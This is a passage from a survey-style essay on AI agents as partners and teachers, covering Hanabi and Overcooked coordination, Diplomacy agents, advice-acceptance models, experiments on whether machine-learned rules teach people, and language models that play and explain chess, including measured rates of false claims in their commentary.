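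Suppose a cook can get through a narrow passage in 10 seconds if the partner steps aside, but takes 30 if they get stuck, while the long way round always takes 15. In self-play, a program's partner is a copy of itself that always steps aside, so the program learns to take the passage and never learns the risk of getting stuck. When it is paired with a person who doesn't know to step aside, the two get stuck, and the trip takes twice as long as the long way round.

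Carroll and colleagues trained a network to imitate people who had played the game in pairs, then trained an agent with this imitation as its partner. Agents trained by self-play scored very highly with copies of themselves but much worse with people. In a test with 60 participants, the agent trained with the imitation scored higher on average than the self-play agents, although it scored lower than they did when paired with a copy of itself.

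The card game Hanabi makes such habits easier to measure. Players work together to lay out cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Good players infer more than a hint literally says, so if a partner points out a red card, they assume it is probably worth playing. Two programs that train together can settle on much stranger codes, such as "red" meaning "discard your oldest card", and still score well as long as both use the same code.

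*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tested how well separately trained agents play the cooperative card game Hanabi together. All the agents learned through the same strong self-play method. An agent averaged 23.97 points with itself but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. A person differs from the agent's training partner even more than an agent from another run does.

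"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination uses a game with ten levers to show why agents trained by self-play can fail with new partners. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the last. Otherwise they get nothing. An agent trained with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, because the copy will always choose the same one. Two agents trained separately have only a one-in-nine chance of settling on the same lever, so their expected payoff is about 0.11. Two strangers do better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out.

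Their remedy, other-play, relabels the interchangeable parts of the game. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score of two strategies, and let φ be a random relabelling, such as a new assignment of the five Hanabi colours. Self-play maximises J(π, π), whereas other-play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings. A code that depends on the colour red fails when the partner's red is the agent's blue, so training removes it. With other-play and an extra task in which the network predicts which of its own cards are playable, agents from separate runs averaged 22.07 points when paired. In a small test with 20 people, the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and the self-play agent 9.15.

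Relabelling removes only arbitrary codes of this kind. It doesn't teach an agent human players' conventions, so the drop from 22 with other programs to about 16 with people is not surprising.

### The teammates people prefer

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, an older type of program that follows rules written by a programmer. The 29 participants played with both without being told which was which, then rated each on teamwork, trust, how well they understood it and other points.

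Team scores with SmartBot and with the learned agent showed no statistically significant difference, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all the ratings and generally viewed the learned agent negatively. An evaluation based only on scores would have missed this preference.

With 29 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. The two programs also differed in many ways besides whether their play was learned or programmed, so the study does not show that learned agents in general are unpleasant partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent with many self-play partners, including half-trained copies that stood in for less skilled players. People scored better with this agent than with a self-play agent, and preferred it.

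Later work has questioned whether training with more varied partners is the only solution. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained an agent with a single partner but constantly changed the kitchen, using a generator that can produce billions of layouts. An agent that never sees the same passage twice cannot develop a convention that depends on it. Their agent worked better with people than the alternatives they tested, and it needed no human data. These results suggest that much of the trouble earlier studies attributed to self-play came from using it in one fixed kitchen.

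Testing with people remains slow and hard to repeat. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaces human partners in Hanabi with programs trained on a large collection of human games. Other researchers can test their agents with these programs but receive only 3,079 of the games for training, which makes it harder to succeed by simply copying human play.

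### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation and competition. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. An army usually needs support from a neighbour's army to advance, so players need allies to make much progress. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

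A program that learns this game only from copies of itself may arrive at customs that make it hard for people to read its offers of support. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues kept their agent, Diplodocus, close to human play during self-play training. They began with a network τ that imitates people, in which τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a. Training then looks for a strategy π that makes

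(expected value of π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

as large as possible. The second part measures how far π has moved from human play, and λ sets the price of moving. If the values u(a) of the actions are fixed, the best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, but A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. With λ = 1, the agent plays B about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.25, it plays B about 86% of the time. A large λ makes the agent imitate people, while a λ near zero makes it an ordinary reward-maximising program. If people never choose an action, τ(a) = 0 and the agent never plays it, however valuable it is.

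In a Diplomacy tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating. Staying close to human habits did not stop the program from beating most of the people, because winning depended on other players responding as it expected.

Meta's agent Cicero, which also negotiated in English, used a related method. In 40 games in an online league in 2022, it scored more than twice the average of the human players and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But both agents still aimed to win for themselves. A Diplomacy player can profit from an ally's trust and then attack, so a high score is evidence that people could work with the program, but not that it was good for them.

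### Accuracy and the quality of a team's decisions

The same question arises when a program gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues modeled it mathematically in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021). In their model, the person sees a recommendation with a confidence c, the probability that it is right, and either accepts it or solves the problem alone. Solving it alone succeeds with probability a and takes effort λ (unrelated to the λ in Diplomacy). A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −β.

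Accepting has the expected value c − (1 − c)β, and solving the problem has the expected value a − (1 − a)β − λ. The two are equal when

c = a − λ/(1 + β),

so a rational person accepts any recommendation above this level of confidence. The program's accuracy below the threshold makes no difference to the team, because the person ignores it there.

In an invented example, a person is right 90% of the time and can work without effort. Program 1 is also right 90% of the time, but it is equally confident in every case. The person gains nothing from it, so the team is right 90% of the time. Program 2 is right in 99% of one half of the cases and 70% of the other half, an average of 84.5%. Its stated confidence shows which half a case belongs to, so the person accepts its advice in the first half and decides alone in the second. The team is then right in (99 + 90)/2 = 94.5% of cases, although Program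 2 is less accurate than Program 1.

Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for the team's expected value on several real data sets and found that the most accurate model was sometimes not the best teammate. The gain depends on people knowing how reliable they and the program are. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) consider it a strong assumption that people are this rational, and replace it with a rule about trust. Under this rule, people keep their own answer when they feel sure, and otherwise accept the program's answer with probability r, the share of the cases they feel sure about in which the program agrees with them.

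Under this rule, a program that contradicts people when they feel sure loses influence when they are unsure and need its help. Suppose that in unsure cases the person is wrong 40% of the time and the program 20%. If the program disagrees with the person in a quarter of the sure cases, the person follows it in only 75% of the unsure ones. The team's error rate in unsure cases is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%, compared with 20% if the person always followed the program.

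Amin and colleagues then prove a theorem about a single model with one set of parameters θ. Let L_a be its disagreement with the person in sure cases and L_c its errors in unsure cases. The theorem concerns T(θ), the amount by which L_c rises for each unit by which L_a falls, when training adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers L_a fastest:

T(θ) ≥ (λ_r/κ) · (d_c/d_a) · (−cos φ)

Here d_a is the distance from θ to the parameters that are best for agreement, and d_c is the distance from θ to those that are best for covering errors. φ is the angle between the directions in which the two losses rise fastest, and λ_r compares how sharply the losses curve. κ equals 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy in sure cases. If α falls from 0.9 to 0.6, κ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the bound becomes four times as large. As the model approaches the best point for agreement, d_a goes to zero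 and T grows without limit.

The proof assumes a simple form of model (logistic loss with a penalty on large parameters), two possible answers, and errors by the person and the model that are independent in a certain sense. The two goals must also have different best parameters and keep pulling in opposite directions near the best point for agreement. Close to that point, the amount of the other goal given up for each unit of agreement gained grows without limit, because almost no agreement is left to gain, but the total given up stays finite.

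The cases where people are sure and the cases where they are unsure do not overlap, so a flexible enough model could in principle agree with people in the first kind and correct them in the second. Amin and colleagues' own remedy does much the same. They train one specialist model to agree with people and another to correct their errors, then show the person the more confident model's answer. This combination is still a fixed rule that turns each case into an answer, so the theorem restricts only models too simple to treat the two kinds of case differently.

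They tested the systems on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse:

| System | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to cover people's errors | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
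| Two specialists, chosen by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People working alone were right 65.1% of the time. The model trained to make up for people's errors was almost 9 percentage points less accurate than the standard model, yet people working with it did slightly better. This supports Bansal and colleagues' point that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well it will work with people. But the system that produced the best team results was also the most accurate by itself, and it would have done better without a human partner.

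Amin and colleagues simulated people's decisions with these systems instead of having people use them. They estimated people's accuracy and confidence from a pilot study of 500 images, then applied their own rule about trust. The rule also assumes that a person who feels sure never changes their mind, so a program gains nothing by pointing out a mistake the person is confident about and loses trust if it tries. A program designed on that assumption to advise doctors would not point out some of the errors most worth catching.

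### Whether the fault lies in the objective

A simple defence of optimisation is that these programs did what their training rewarded, so anyone who wants a good partner should reward programs for being one. Leela was a poor senior because its developers had trained it for a game without partners. When Hamade and colleagues trained the same network for tag-team chess, it became a better senior. When Hu and colleagues changed what their Hanabi agents maximised, the private codes largely disappeared. The defence fits the argument of *Reward is enough*, since an environment that contains partners requires abilities that ordinary chess does not.

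The evidence supports the defence as far as team scores are concerned, but it also shows that an incomplete objective can weaken a useful ability, even if optimisation itself is not to blame. Hamade and colleagues trained a version of the attuned agent that learned from Leela's moves but not from Maia's. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, far more than the usual version, but only 52% in tag-team play, where the usual version scored 55%. A project that accepts changes by Elo rating alone would keep the version that is worse with a partner.

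Choosing a better objective is harder than the defence suggests. A person cannot play millions of training games, so developers use a substitute, such as an imitation of people, a set of rules about trust or a varied population of programs. The agent then adapts to the substitute, as the tree agent did when it learned traps that worked on one version of Maia and failed on another. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues also cared about qualities that the Hanabi score does not measure. A developer could add participants' ratings to the objective, but that would train the program to be liked, which is different from being useful.

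Hamade and colleagues suggest a way to define one of the missing qualities, interpretability, without relying on anyone's opinion. A move is interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. A program can meet this definition without giving reasons, so the player may still not know why the move was good. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe Maia and Allie as human-like opponents and teaching tools, but neither program explains its moves.

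## Experiments on whether machine-learned rules teach people

To find out whether an explanation helps people learn, researchers can give it to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how both do on new problems. Michie built this comparison into a grading of machine learning that he proposed in 1988:

- A weak learner is a program whose predictions improve as it receives more data.
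- A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in symbols, for example as written rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who studied only the examples.

The ultra-strong grade makes explanation measurable. Developers can't reach it by showing that a rule looks clear or that people like it. Showing that people improve isn't enough either, because most people improve with practice.

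Plaat judges in a textbook that AlphaGo meets only the weak grade. In Michie's terms, the Go professionals and chess grandmasters who learned from such programs were studying examples, and an explanation has to teach people more than examples alone do.

For many years researchers could easily score predictions but had no agreed way to score comprehensibility, and the field kept only the predictive part of Michie's proposal. By 1997 Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning, a standard one, referred only to predictive accuracy.

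### A reading test for programs

Stephen Muggleton, who wrote CIGOL, worked with Ute Schmid and others on the missing measure. Their 2018 paper, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, takes its measure from school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people from a given population classify new cases after studying the program briefly, without looking at it again. The score therefore depends on the readers as well as the program.

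One of their test programs defines two relations, p1 and p. The relation p1 holds between two people if the first is a parent of the second, and p holds between X and Y if p1 links X to some Z and Z to Y. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p holds between John and Harry. A reader who recognises p as "grandparent" can work this out without tracing the links. In the experiments, people understood a program better when they could recognise its relations, and those who took a long time to read it tended to understand it less well.

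To test for ultra-strong learning, Muggleton and colleagues took a relation of the same structure and disguised it as chemistry, using uninformative names such as q1, q2 and "exo". The program learned its rules by inductive logic programming, which uses examples and background knowledge to look for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who already knew Prolog, a programming language made of such rules. They could not work out the relation from the examples, but they applied the program's definition correctly when they received it. Muggleton and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant and call it the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

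The comparison favored the program. In one condition people had to discover a rule and then apply it, while in the other they only had to apply it. Their training had also prepared them to read rules in this form. Still, the result shows that people can use some rules they could not have found.

People can also use a rule without knowing why it works. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) calls a model explainable if an expert understands it and can apply it to new cases, and explained only if the expert also accepts it given what else is known in the field. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were explainable but not explained until physicists had a theory to account for them. The reading test measures only whether a model is explainable in this sense.

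### Learning to win on three islands

Playing a game takes more than classification, because a good move depends on what the opponent can do next. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) studied noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using two programs that learn rules for winning.

The first program, MIGO, started with only the ability to generate legal moves and recognise a win or a draw. It learned by playing against a perfect opponent. Its rule for winning in two moves amounts to making a move after which your opponent cannot win immediately and cannot stop you from winning on your next turn. The rule is correct and symbolic, but a person applying it has to check every possible reply, much as a search program does.

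The second program, MIPlain, received one more idea from the researchers, the number of pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. With this idea it learned the following rules for X, who moves first:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that your opponent's block leaves you with no pair in a position you can win in two.

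An invented game illustrates all three. X has the top-left corner and O has the middle of the top row. X takes the centre, which makes one pair along the diagonal, so O has to block in the bottom-right corner. X then takes the middle of the left column. This makes two pairs, one in the left column and one in the middle row, while O's two marks share no line. O can block only one pair, so X completes the other.

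Three early trials, with students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and paid workers online, used noughts and crosses, which most adults already know. The explanations had no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think the adults had little left to learn and the children received too much information at once. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set matches a line in noughts and crosses, but the board looks different.

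Participants first answered 15 questions, five for each length of win. They then trained on nine further positions and learned after each choice which move was right. One group also saw an explanation, with the relevant territories highlighted. For a win in two, this group read that the right move obtained two pairs and that the opponent had none, and that a wrong move did not obtain enough pairs. Finally, everyone answered rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15 questions.

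Of 90 online participants, Ai and colleagues analysed 58 whose first scores were neither very high nor very low, 29 in each group:

| Rule | Clauses (if-then statements) | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 1 | No significant difference |
| Win in two | 2 | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | 7 | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The two groups started level on the win-in-three questions, and then the scores of the group with explanations fell. Ai and colleagues conclude that a rule of this kind leaves people worse off than studying the examples by themselves.

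Testing three kinds of question makes a chance difference more likely, so a cautious correction multiplies each p-value by three. This gives 0.015 for the harm, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.084 for the benefit, which is above it. On these figures, the evidence that a long rule can hurt is stronger than the evidence that a short one helps. Both findings come from one sample of 58 people. A second sample, of students in Bamberg, left only nine people in the analysis, seven of whom had received explanations, which was too few to settle anything.

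### The limits on a usable rule

Ai and colleagues explain the results with two limits, which they together call a cognitive window. This is a measurable concept related to Michie's human window.

The first limit concerns the size of the rule. They assume that a person who learns a rule searches through possible rules, as the program does. The program builds each clause from one of m templates, and fills its conclusion and up to j conditions with any of p known relations. There are then m · p^(1+j) possible clauses, and the number of possible rules with n clauses is

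B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n).

In the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so there are 32 possible clauses. There are 32² = 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven, the number in the win-in-three rule. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for the students.

The second limit concerns the work of applying the rule, measured by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. A board takes 10, one for the board itself and one for each square, and finding a single legal move takes 34 in the paper's example. An explanation should help only if it makes the total lower than using the basic rules of the game alone. The win-in-one rule fails because "complete a line" saves no work. The win-in-two rule passes because counting pairs takes fewer symbols than checking replies, and it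 is also short enough to learn. The win-in-three rule saves work too, but it is too long to learn.

They think the harm comes from learning only part of a long rule. In the invented game above, for example, X could remember only "obtain one pair" and take the bottom-right corner instead of the centre. X would again have one pair on the diagonal, but O's block would now be in the centre, where it gives O a pair down the middle column. X would have to stop that threat and would lose the forced win. Someone who had never heard of pairs might have looked one move further ahead and avoided the mistake.

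Ai and colleagues derived the size limits from how much of the win-in-three rule participants could put into words after the test, then used those limits to explain the scores in the same experiment. A fair test of the limits would need new rules of different lengths and new participants.

The written answers also show that people can play better without describing their strategy better. Only 2 of 37 answers from online participants who had received explanations described how to win in two well, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had learned alone. The students did better, with 9 good answers out of 23 after explanations and 1 out of 9 without. These shares may be too low, because the researchers asked first about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over. Nobody in any group described well how to win in three.

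MIPlain's rules are all symbolic, so every one meets Michie's strong grade, but only one came near the ultra-strong grade. Rules that are readable and true therefore do not necessarily teach people.

### Teaching the parts first

If a long rule overwhelms people, a teacher can divide it and begin with the simplest part. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, using sorting instead of a game. Participants ordered fruits by weight, using a balance to compare two at a time.

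One efficient way to sort is to merge short ordered sequences into longer ones. To merge 4, 6 with 2, 5, a person repeatedly compares the first remaining item in each sequence and puts down the smaller one, which gives 2, 4, 5, 6. To sort a whole list, the person starts with single items and keeps merging until one sequence remains. A learning program needed three clauses to express the sorting rule if it already had a rule for merging, and five if it did not. Ai and colleagues expected that people would also benefit from learning to merge before learning to sort.

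The researchers divided participants into four groups. Two learned merging before sorting, and two learned sorting first. Within each pair, one group saw explanations of merging from the machine-learned rules and the other did not. The analysis covered the 79 of 124 online participants who had middling scores on a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers scored sorting by the correlation between a participant's order and the correct one.

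People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task. The cognitive window predicts no benefit for merging, because the program's rule took no less effort to apply than the simplest solution. But 20 people per group could also have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

Recent practice may also explain some of the merging-first groups' advantage. Everyone took the sorting test at the end, so these groups had practised sorting just before it, while the others had the merging lesson between their sorting practice and the test.

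Ai and colleagues also compared each person's weighings with those of standard sorting methods. They argue that explanations helped people adopt better strategies, but the results are mixed. Among people who learned merging first, the share of attempts that resembled sorting by merging rose from 2.5% in training to 10% in the test without explanations, but only from 0 to 2.5% with them. With explanations, the share resembling quicksort, another efficient method, rose from 17.5% to 23.8%.

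### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game and the sorting study, researchers turned the learned rules into sentences by hand, and had to do so again for each task. A language model could take over this work. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, built a system to try it:

1. A logic-learning program derives a strategy from examples.
2. Two language models specialised in computer code describe the resulting rules in plain English.
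3. A larger language model turns the descriptions into an explanation for a reader without technical knowledge.
4. Three language models score the explanations, and people check the best quarter and choose which to use.

The strategy was for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. One of its gates is broken, and each test divides the gates into those that may be faulty and those that must be working. The best first test makes the division as even as possible. If p is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the information gained is

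H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With six suspects, a test that splits them three and three yields 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other five yields 0.65 bits. Participants scored between 0 and 1 depending on how informative their chosen test was, with 1 for the best available. They then had to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list, two related problems that showed whether they could transfer the strategy.

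Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the model-written ones and 42 read short texts by human experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Across the whole sample, therefore, neither the model-written explanations nor the expert texts reached Michie's ultra-strong grade.

Ai and colleagues found a difference when they looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those with expert texts beat both those who had learned alone and those with model-written texts by about one standard deviation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They chose to split off this group after the main tests, and the split leaves fewer than 20 people per condition on average, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the finding.

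Length may explain the difference. The experts explain how to choose a test in 38 words: note the sizes of the two groups for each test, and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The model's version has more than 300 words and introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", before giving the same advice. By the reasoning of the Island Game study, reading it may take more effort than solving the problem.

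The language models used as judges did not penalise this kind of length. For the Island Game, they preferred new model-written explanations to the earlier study's templates, including the template that had helped people win in two. They also gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation of the circuit task whose method was wrong for many circuits. These scores did not track what people learned, so they would be a poor basis for a developer's choice of explanations.

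The system used models from early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its failure is weak evidence about newer models. Better writing would still need a human trial, because the judges' scores in this study were no substitute for one.

### From noughts and crosses to larger games

Ai and colleagues describe the domain of their Island Game study as rather narrow. Every rule that MIPlain learned was exactly right. Most useful advice about a full game of chess has exceptions, so a learner also has to know when to ignore it.

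The researchers also supplied the helpful idea in the experiment, the pair. MIPlain combined it with legal moves into a good rule, but a program for a larger game would need to be given many such ideas. Even then, its rules may be hard to follow, since chess experts had difficulty understanding the decision trees that early programs learned from hand-picked features.

These differences suggest that explaining a strong chess program will be harder than explaining how to win at noughts and crosses. If seven clauses were too many in a game with nine squares, an accurate rule for a chess middlegame will probably be too long for a beginner. The harm found in these experiments may therefore be more likely than the benefit to occur in larger games.

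Two other differences favour larger games. First, the limit depends on the reader, as the gap between the students and the online participants suggests. A strong chess player has names for hundreds of patterns, such as "passed pawn", that a novice would need many clauses to define, so a rule that uses those names is short for the strong player. Second, the experiments gave people an hour or less, whereas Roycroft studied his endgame table at length and Go professionals have used their programs for years. Someone who half-learns a rule in one session may master it by the tenth, but none of these studies followed people long enough to find out.

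Muggleton and Ai's experiments had a comparison group, unlike the grandmaster study, but used easier material. A chess experiment could combine a comparison group with difficult material by giving two groups of players the same positions and engine moves, adding explanations for only one group, and testing both on new positions some weeks later.

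## Language models that play chess and explain their moves

Testing explanations in real chess requires a program that can find strong moves and write about them. In 2026, programs that could do one still mostly could not do the other. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) notes that the World Computer Chess Championship closed in 2024 after 50 years because its organisers no longer saw research value in stronger engines. It quotes Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, who said that people can still disagree with an engine, "but we have lost the ability to explain why".

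Language models, which generate text one fragment at a time, could discuss chess at length but played it badly. In 2023, however, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to write English, could beat him at chess. GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

General language models have improved since then. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University had three of them play 32 games each against chess engines of different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a rating of 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna 1822 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games. Gemini and Sol play far better than the average Lichess user but far worse than a grandmaster, so they will sometimes give a fluent explanation for a bad move.

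### Joining a chess network to a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN to combine the two abilities in one program. They connected a network from Leela Chess Zero, which plays at close to superhuman strength even without search, to SmolLM3, a small general language model with little or no training in chess. The Leela network turns a position into activations for each of the 64 squares. New layers inside the language model let it use these activations as it generates each word.

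At first the researchers left both networks frozen, meaning that training did not change their parameters, and trained only the connection. They used questions whose answers a simple program could generate and check, in four stages:

1. Which pieces stand where in the current position?
2. Which moves, captures and checks are possible in it?
3. Where will the pieces stand after a given sequence of up to eight moves?
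4. Which moves, captures and checks will be possible then?

The model answered at least 96% of new questions correctly at every stage. It could now read the board through Leela's activations, but it had not been trained on any explanations. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations for 15,000 positions, discarded those that recommended illegal or bad moves, and trained the model on the remaining 8,600 or so. This version had a rating of 1782.

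It then improved through repeated rounds of training on its own analysis:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the three positions that these moves lead to. If Stockfish finds that one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
3. The move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation becomes the recommendation. Another language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position, under instructions to add no chess ideas of its own.
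4. The researchers keep the merged explanation if Stockfish prefers its line of play to the one in the model's first attempt.
5. The model trains on the explanations they keep, and the next round begins.

Suppose the evaluations after moves X, Y and Z are −0.5, +0.2 and +0.9 from the opponent's side. X is the best move and is worth +0.5 to the player. This is minimax, as in Shannon's design, but each number comes with a text. If the text for Y describes how the opponent's knight can then win a pawn, the merged explanation can give that as the reason for rejecting Y. An ordinary search would keep only the number for X.

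QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, though it fell from 2539 to 2434 in one of them. A rating based on 32 games is rough, with a margin of error of about 160 points either way by a simple calculation from the list of opponents. Chance may therefore explain both the drop and the 33-point gap between QUEEN and the median grandmaster. QUEEN's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to attribute to chance.

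Both Leela and the questions were essential. Bhaskar and colleagues trained one version with a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations, and another without the questions. After learning from Sol's explanations, each was rated 514, the value the researchers' method gives to a program that loses all 32 games.

They also tried to do without Sol by filling sentence templates with terms from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. One resulting text recommends a knight move because it centralises the knight, gives it more scope and leaves an enemy pawn undefended. A model that started from these texts reached 2115 at once and 2497 after three more rounds. The model that started from Sol's texts reached 1782 and 2346. The old terms were still useful for explaining moves, although they no longer helped Stockfish win.

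### What the words leave out

QUEEN plays worse than the Leela network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting Leela's knowledge into language, and call it a form of "verbalization debt".

The term comes from work on a similar program called LLAMIA. In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one language model to consult Leela. Both received a text list of Leela's best moves with their probabilities and values. One version also received Leela's activations, converted into 32 artificial "words" that the model could process but no person could read. The tasks included predicting human moves, judging puzzles and writing commentary.

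The version with the activations did better on every task, and its lead grew during training. A larger language model did not close the gap. The text-only version barely improved at commentary or at predicting which puzzles people find interesting. Human raters also preferred the commentary from the version with the activations for its strategic insight and depth of explanation.

The text in this comparison was only a short list of moves and numbers, so the experiment measures what that list leaves out. A fuller description might leave out less. In QUEEN's case, some of the gap may also come from errors common in small language models, such as losing track of the pieces over a long sequence of moves. Neither result establishes a limit on how much chess knowledge words can express.

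### How good QUEEN's explanations are

Bhaskar and colleagues judged explanations in three ways. They measured playing strength to test whether the recommended moves were good. They used Stockfish to look for mistakes in the line of play that each explanation predicted, on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the text from 1 to 5.

| | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
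|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| First move not a mistake (puzzles) | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Whole line free of mistakes (puzzles) | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Whole line free of mistakes (ordinary positions) | 66.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mark for the moves discussed | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Mark for the use of chess concepts | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Mark for fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

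QUEEN was the strongest player of the three but the worst at using chess concepts correctly. Its average score was below 3, the judge's rating for an explanation that is generally correct but contains serious errors about patterns or themes. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Stockfish removes bad moves from the training texts but does not check statements such as "this knight has an outpost", so such errors can pass from one round to the next.

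A sample explanation in their paper contains two such errors. It says a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, although knights start on b8 and g8. It also presents Black's two bishops as an asset, though White also has two. The move it recommends, queen to c2, is reasonable, but a beginner who trusted the explanation because of the move would learn something false.

The marks are uncertain because the judge, Sol, was also one of the models being marked, and it gave itself the highest mark for concepts. The researchers gave it Stockfish's analysis of each position, which helps it spot bad moves but not misused concepts. They did not have chess players assess the explanations.

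### False statements in chess commentary

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter test called ACT-Eval in *Hallucinations on the Board*. A language model splits a commentary into small claims, and chess software supplies the facts for checking each one. For example, one commentary stated that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. Only the first claim is true, because the queen does not attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

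The researchers asked language models, with and without access to chess software, to explain moves in 325 positions to an intermediate player. For 125 of these positions, they counted how many of the points made by expert annotators each explanation covered.

| Model | False claims, without software | False claims, with software | Expert points covered, without | Expert points covered, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
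| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Access to software reduced false claims for every model. It helped even more with recognising bad moves. Without it, GPT-5.4 called 39 of 265 moves bad, but its published score implies that these included only about 5 of the 41 moves that really were bad. With it, GPT-5.4 found all 41, but it could read the verdict from the engine, so this is not evidence that it understood the moves any better. An engine can confirm that a claim is true, but a commentator still has to decide which true claims matter, and GPT-5.4 covered no more of the experts' points with the software than without it.

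The real error rates may be higher. Four experienced players checked a sample of the claims and agreed with most of the judge's findings of error, but they also rejected many claims that it had accepted.

Hebbar and colleagues also tested an older method in which a language model scores the whole commentary. Of 264 commentaries in which at least half of the claims were false, about 40% scored 4 or more out of 5 for relevance. This is a reason for caution about any score from a language model, including those for QUEEN, although Sol is a newer judge and had different instructions.

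### Testing whether a reason carries over to other positions

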